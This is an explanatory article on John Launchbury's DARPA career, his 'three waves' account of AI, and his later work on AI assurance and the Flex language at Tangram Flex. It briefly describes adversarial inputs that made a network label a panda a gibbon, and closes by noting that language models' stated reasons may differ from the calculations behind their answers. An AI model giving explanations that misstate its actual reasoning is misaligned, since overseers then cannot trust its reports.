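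He illustrated this with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. If police had a photograph of a suspect but did not want to publish it, they could turn the face into an encrypted "fingerprint" and send that to people's phones, where an app would compare it with the faces in the owner's pictures. The app would then ask the owner whether to share any matching picture with the police. Launchbury admitted that the idea sounds at first like "privacy violations all over the place". The design protects the phone's owner, who can refuse to share. It gives less protection to the person the police are looking for, and a government could use it just as well to find a dissident.

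Baron (2019), in *DARPA's Investments in Real World Cryptography*, described a less troubling demonstration. Several nations want to send aid ships to a country with ten ports. The organisers need to know each ship's position, speed and draught, and each port's depth and free berths, but the governments may want to keep these secret. The demonstration used secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their data to one another. It matched ships to suitable ports and spread them evenly. Baron gave no measure of progress for Brandeis comparable to PROCEED's figures, so its achievements are harder to judge.

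Galois had a part in all three programs. According to Galois' *PROCEED*, the company coordinated research for that program. It also worked on HACMS and later won a $6.2 million contract to measure how well Brandeis systems protected privacy. Launchbury had left Galois before he joined DARPA. Galois did not mention a recusal when it announced his appointment, and there is no known public record of one.

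### Running the office

As director, Launchbury oversaw many programs that other people had started or were running. The best known was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between computer systems that had to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA had launched it in 2013 and held the final in August 2016. Another program was meant to let engineers restore power within seven days of a cyberattack on the electric grid.

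Launchbury did not expect technology alone to fix cybersecurity. In the Pacific Council's *Cyber Threats are Among the Most Serious Facing the U.S* (2017), he said that for years people had been building "vulnerable software on top of vulnerable software". He thought many organisations accepted the risk because successful attacks had not yet cost them enough to justify paying for prevention.

Explainable AI, a program to make machine-learning systems give reasons for their conclusions, began to take shape while he was director. Intelligence Community News reported in August 2016 that DARPA would hold a meeting for researchers who wanted to take part. By then, the program was central to Launchbury's public account of AI.

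### The three waves

In a talk description published by Galois, Launchbury said that he began speaking about "three waves" of AI in 2015. He wanted to make sense of the sudden progress in machine learning and show where I2O's programs fitted in. The fullest written version is Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, which dates from after the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA released a video of the talk shortly before March 2017, when Opus Research's *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017) discussed it.

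The talk treats intelligence as the ability to process information and divides it into four abilities. Perceiving means taking in what is happening in the outside world. Learning means improving from data or experience. Abstracting means taking knowledge gained at one level and applying it at another, and reasoning means working out what follows from the facts in order to plan and decide. Launchbury rated each wave on all four:

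| Ability | Handcrafted knowledge | Statistical learning | Contextual adaptation (his forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | poor | very good | good |
| Learning | none | very good, with enough data | good, even from a few examples |
| Abstracting | none | none | perhaps some |
| Reasoning | very good on narrow problems | minimal | good |

These ratings are his judgements, and he did not propose a test for measuring them.

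The first wave is handcrafted knowledge, in which experts write down rules and a computer works out their consequences. Launchbury's example was TurboTax, a program for preparing tax returns. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to a customer's figures. It reasons well about tax but cannot learn or deal with anything outside its forms. Launchbury did not consider such systems obsolete, and he classed the methods that won the Cyber Grand Challenge as first-wave.

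The weakness of first-wave systems showed in DARPA's 2004 race for driverless cars, which covered about 150 miles of desert. No car got further than eight miles, partly because the vision systems could not tell whether a dark shape was a rock or a shadow. Five cars finished the race a year later. Launchbury attributed the change to machine learning and to methods that handled information as probabilities, which belong to his second wave, statistical learning.

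He explained this wave geometrically. A photograph with 10,000 pixels can be treated as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. Most points in that space look like random static. Pictures of real things form thin, curved clusters called manifolds. To recognise a face, a system has to separate that face's cluster from the others, but the clusters are often tangled together, so a simple boundary can't separate them.

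A neural network separates them by "stretching and squashing" the space in layers, each of which performs a simple calculation on the output of the one before. For example, suppose that the points −3 and 3 on a line belong to one group, and −1 and 1 to another. No single cut can separate the groups. But if a layer folds the line at zero, so that −3 lands on 3 and −1 on 1, a cut at 2 separates them. A real network makes many such changes in a space with thousands of dimensions.

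A neural network starts with random calculations and gets the wrong answer. The training procedure then adjusts the calculations slightly to bring the answer closer to the right one, without a person specifying the changes, and repeats this for perhaps 50,000 or 100,000 examples. Launchbury called neural networks "spreadsheets on steroids", by which he meant that the individual calculations are simple even though the results are powerful.

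He called these systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". A system may label almost every picture correctly and then make a mistake that no person would. In one of his examples, a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda. An engineer then used the network's own calculations to design a pattern too faint for people to see. When the pattern was added to the photograph, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. High average accuracy therefore gives military users little protection against an enemy who can search for inputs that the system gets wrong.

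Launchbury hoped that a third wave, contextual adaptation, would overcome this. Its systems would build models that explain how things work, and use them to interpret new situations. When a second-wave system labelled a picture a cat, the only explanation it could provide was that "cat" had the highest probability, whereas a third-wave system could also identify the ears, paws and fur as reasons.

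He also expected such systems to need far less data. To recognise handwritten digits, a statistical system might need 50,000 examples or more, whereas a child needs only a few. Launchbury described an alternative that starts with a model of how a hand moves when it writes. The system learns the strokes for each digit from one or two examples. Given a new image, it checks whether the strokes for a 4 or a 9 would come closer to producing it. The strokes also explain the system's answer in a way that a person can check. Launchbury said researchers were only starting to build systems like this and much work remained.

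### Objections and influence

*Third Wave AI?*, a post about DARPA's plans on the blog Conscious Entities, objected that the first wave lumps together "some very different approaches". Launchbury's own examples support this. TurboTax applies rules that experts wrote, while a classic chess program gets most of its strength from searching millions of possible positions. The boundary with the second wave is also blurred. DARPA's slides put AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016, in the second wave, but it combined neural networks with a search of possible moves.

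The post also called the scheme "a bit of a rhetorical trick" because it makes the third wave look inevitable by leaving out the dead ends and the periods when funding for AI collapsed. This is a fair criticism of the word "wave", since the first two waves are groups of existing methods, while the third was mostly a list of things Launchbury wanted AI to do. The post also warned that if people insist on explanations they can understand, they may give up useful systems whose reasoning is too complicated for anyone to follow. The scheme works better as an explanation of what DARPA wanted to fund than as a history of AI or a prediction.

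DARPA's leaders quickly adopted the three waves. Arati Prabhakar, the agency's director, presented them with the same four abilities and some of the same examples in slides titled *Powerful But Limited*. The slides are undated, but they mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users taught to post offensive messages in March 2016. DARPA (2017) records that Prabhakar left in January 2017, so she must have prepared the slides between those dates, before Opus Research wrote about Launchbury's video.

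In September 2018, after Launchbury had left, DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programs. It justified the campaign with his three waves and used his phrase "contextual adaptation" for the goal. A month later DARPA's deputy director, Highnam (2018), summed up the waves as "describe", "recognize" and "explain". William Scherlis, a later director of I2O, still used the scheme, and ExecutiveGov reported that he saw the third wave as combining elements of the other two.

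## What has he done and said since leaving DARPA?

Launchbury was back at Galois as chief scientist by early September 2017, after three years at DARPA. Galois announced that he would bring government and industry leaders together to agree on how to secure critical systems. He would also lead its work with companies that wanted to prove their software safe and reliable. The aim was to rebuild vulnerable systems as well as monitor them for signs of attack. Launchbury said he saw "emerging industrial and political will" to do this on a national scale.

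It is hard to tell how much of Galois's later work is Launchbury's. The company's profile *John Launchbury*, on its site in August 2026, still lists him as chief scientist and describes the job much as the 2017 announcement did, but names no projects. The clearest public evidence of his work since 2017 is a few talks and a second company, Tangram Flex.

### Assuring AI

On 5 September 2017 Launchbury gave a keynote at a functional programming conference in Oxford about how to verify AI systems. In *Assuring AI*, Launchbury (2017) found it ironic that detailed proofs about ordinary systems software were finally becoming feasible just as people wanted proofs about very different things, such as face recognition and self-driving cars. He was working on the question before he left DARPA, since he had already used the same abstract for another conference that year, and the page for that talk,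 *Keynote Presentation* (2017), still describes him as director of I2O.

His first example was face recognition, where he said it was unclear even how to state what "correct" means. A proof needs a precise statement to prove. For a program that sorts a list, it is easy to state that the output must contain the same items as the input, in increasing order. To prove that a face recognition system answers "Alice" exactly when a photograph shows Alice, an engineer would need a mathematical definition of which grids of pixels show Alice. Nobody can write that definition, and an engineer who had it would have little need to train a neural network.

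Engineers can state narrower properties. For example, they can try to prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label on a particular photograph. A proof would rule out, for that photograph, the trick that made a system label a panda as a gibbon. But a system that labeled the panda as a gibbon both before and after the change would also pass.

Self-driving cars pose a different problem. The requirement that a car not hit pedestrians is easy to state, but proving that a car meets it takes a mathematical model of the road, the weather and other people's behaviour, since the outcome depends on all of them. Launchbury suggested some ways researchers might start on such problems, but did not claim to have solved them.

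### Tangram Flex

Galois announced in August 2018 that it was spinning out Tangram Flex, with Launchbury as chief technology officer. The company, based in Dayton, Ohio, makes tools for what DARPA calls component-based open architectures. Engineers divide such a system into components, such as navigation, radar and radio, and publish the format of the messages that pass between them. Another supplier can then replace the radar without redesigning the rest. "Open" refers to the published interfaces, and the code inside each component can remain secret.

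Military systems need this because they last for decades and come from many contractors. In Intelligence Community News' *Galois spins out systems re-engineering company Tangram Flex*, Launchbury said changing one small component of a fighter jet or an industrial system often takes years and millions of dollars. Much of the work goes into "glue code", which translates between components that were never designed to work together. In *Flex*, Launchbury (2026) wrote that this code takes months to develop and introduces bugs, and that engineers must start again whenever a requirement changes. The US Defense Department now requires modular, open designs and wants its land, sea, air, space and cyber systems to share data, but Launchbury thought the engineering lagged behind the policy.

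Tangram Flex's answer is Flex, a domain-specific language for describing messages and the conversions between them. Suppose that one aircraft system reports altitude in feet and another expects metres. An engineer describes both message formats, listing the fields in each, and then writes a conversion that includes a line such as

```
altitudeMeters = i.altitudeFeet * feet2meters;
```

where `i` is the incoming message. Software tools generate the working code from this description, so an altitude of 10,000 feet arrives as 3,048 metres. The example is trivial, but real message sets can have hundreds of fields and complicated exchanges back and forth.

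Flex conversions can be chained. If engineers have written a conversion from format A to format B and another from B to C, the tools can combine them to get from A to C. This saves a lot of work when there are many formats. Converting directly between every pair of ten formats, in both directions, would take 10 × 9 = 90 converters. Linking the formats in a chain takes nine links with two converters each, or 18 in all. With twenty formats, the numbers are 380 and 38. But a chain can lose information. If format B has no field for altitude, a message that goes from A to C through B will arrive without its altitude, even if A and C both have that field.

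Launchbury traces Flex to two DARPA programs. HACMS had shown that formal methods could protect military vehicles from hackers. System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE) aimed to let crewed and uncrewed aircraft exchange components and data easily, and produced STITCHES, a set of tools that chained conversions automatically. In his view, both programs worked, but their methods often required specialists, and the defence industry could not put a theorem-proving expert on every project. He and his colleagues therefore made Flex look like C++ or Java, and gave it rules precise enough for tools to generate code that engineers could trust.

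A Flex description can also generate a filter that checks messages before they reach an old system. The filter might reject a message that breaks off partway through. HACMS had shown that such filters could protect old software from known vulnerabilities without changing its code.

Launchbury reports that one organisation expected to spend several months adding a new standard to its systems, but had working code in days. He does not name the organisation, and he was promoting his own company's product, so this shows only that such a saving is possible. The company made Flex freely available in February 2026, hoping it would become an open standard. It still sells tools for the language and would benefit if other contractors adopted Flex.

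Most interface specifications are long PDF or Word documents. In the same article, Launchbury suggests having a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turn such a document into Flex and then validating the result. He says this quickly exposes errors and ambiguities.

This division of labour is sensible, but some mistakes would be easy to miss. In his example, the altitude is an ordinary number, and only the field's name identifies the unit. If the model misread metres as feet, the Flex description could still be valid and the generated code would follow it exactly, but every altitude would be wrong. Somebody would still have to compare the description with the original document or test it on real messages.

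### His role and the company's progress

Launchbury was still chief technology officer of Tangram Flex in autumn 2022, according to DARPA's *Dr. John Launchbury*, a biography for two five-minute talks he gave on "Winning at Cyber". He has probably handed the job over since then. A post dated November 2025 on the company's blog, *The Framework*, names Matt Naveau as chief technology officer. Several unrelated posts have the same date, which suggests that the company moved them to a new site that day and that Naveau took over earlier. The Org's *John Launchbury* still gives Launchbury the title, but that third-party directory is weaker evidence than the company's own blog.

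DARPA also calls him the founder of Tangram Flex. Another directory, Wellfound's *Tangram Flex People*, lists Adam Wick, a principal scientist at Galois, as founder and chief technology officer. Launchbury writes "we founded", so he was probably one of several founders, as he seems to have been at Galois. He represented the company on a panel about military communications in December 2023, according to NDIA's *John Launchbury*, and wrote the February 2026 article for its blog.

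The company has survived and grown. Tangram Flex raised $4.5 million from Hale Capital Partners in December 2018, and by June 2026 Built In's *Tangram Flex* listed 79 employees and current vacancies. When its first chief executive, Ricky Peters, handed over to Caitlin Dohrman, Tangram Flex said revenue had grown by more than 900% under him. The company did not give the starting figure, which may have been small because the firm was new.

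Tangram Flex has its own managers and board, although Galois's chief executive, Rob Wiltbank, has chaired that board and Galois remains a primary owner. Galois has set up several companies this way. In the early 2000s, it built demonstrations of its C translator but then failed to find buyers. Galois's *Spinning Out, Creating Impact* describes a more cautious approach of looking for committed customers before a product is fully developed and spending only what the company can afford to lose. Two of the spin-outs have failed, and other companies have bought two more.

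### What he has said about AI since ChatGPT

Launchbury (2023) returned to the three waves in a talk, *The Trajectory of AI*, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. In the abstract, he wrote that people were making "many crazy claims" about ChatGPT and similar systems. He proposed to use the waves to understand large language models and to discuss how people might choose to use these models. The abstract does not identify the claims, place language models in a wave or recommend particular uses. By his earlier definitions, language models would belong mainly to the second wave, statistical learning, because they get their abilities from patterns in data.

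His suggestion about drafting Flex descriptions is his only known public comment on AI from 2024 to 2026, and he has no known statements on AI risk from those years. Galois has said more about AI. Its *AI for Formal Methods* describes formal methods as too slow and expensive for all but the most critical systems, and says the company is developing interactive tools that use generative AI to make them easier to use.

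### The three waves and AI in 2026

Launchbury rated the second wave's reasoning as minimal and its ability to abstract as nonexistent. He also said its systems needed large amounts of data, made strange individual mistakes and could not give useful reasons for their answers.

AI has clearly passed the limit on reasoning, including in Launchbury's own field. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Proofs like these used to take experts years. Because they cover compiled code, they avoid a weakness in Galois's early work, where a proof covered a program's definition but not the code generated from it.

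The proof has also passed a check by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. In Launchbury's terms, Lean is a first-wave system, since people wrote its rules by hand. It makes up for the main weakness of the second wave, because once Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician can rely on it without trusting the model that found it.

Launchbury gave the shortage of specialists as a reason for designing Flex. That shortage is a smaller obstacle now that models can write such proofs. But his question from 2017 is still difficult, because a computer can prove a property only after somebody has stated it, and there is still no mathematical definition of a picture of Alice.

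Whether AI has passed this limit depends on what he meant by abstraction. He defined it as applying knowledge from one level at another, but did not specify what counts as a level or how to test for it. A security proof can cover every input a program might receive, so writing one seems to take some abstraction, and his rating of "none" looks too low. His defenders could reply that a system that can write such proofs belongs to the third wave, but if every statistical system that learns to reason moves there, no result could contradict what he said about the second.

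Language models still need far more training text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But once trained, they can often pick up a new task from two or three examples in a user's request, an ability Launchbury had expected of the third wave.

AI's progress in overcoming the limit on reliability is harder to judge, because Launchbury gave no error rate for "individually unreliable". Attackers can still design inputs that make models fail, as in his panda example.

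Current models can also give the kind of explanation he wanted, such as listing the ears, paws and fur that show a picture is of a cat. But they generate the explanation in the same way as any other text, and the reasons they give may differ from the calculations that produced the answer. Launchbury's third-wave handwriting system was supposed to avoid this problem by explaining its answer with the same strokes it had used to recognise the digit.
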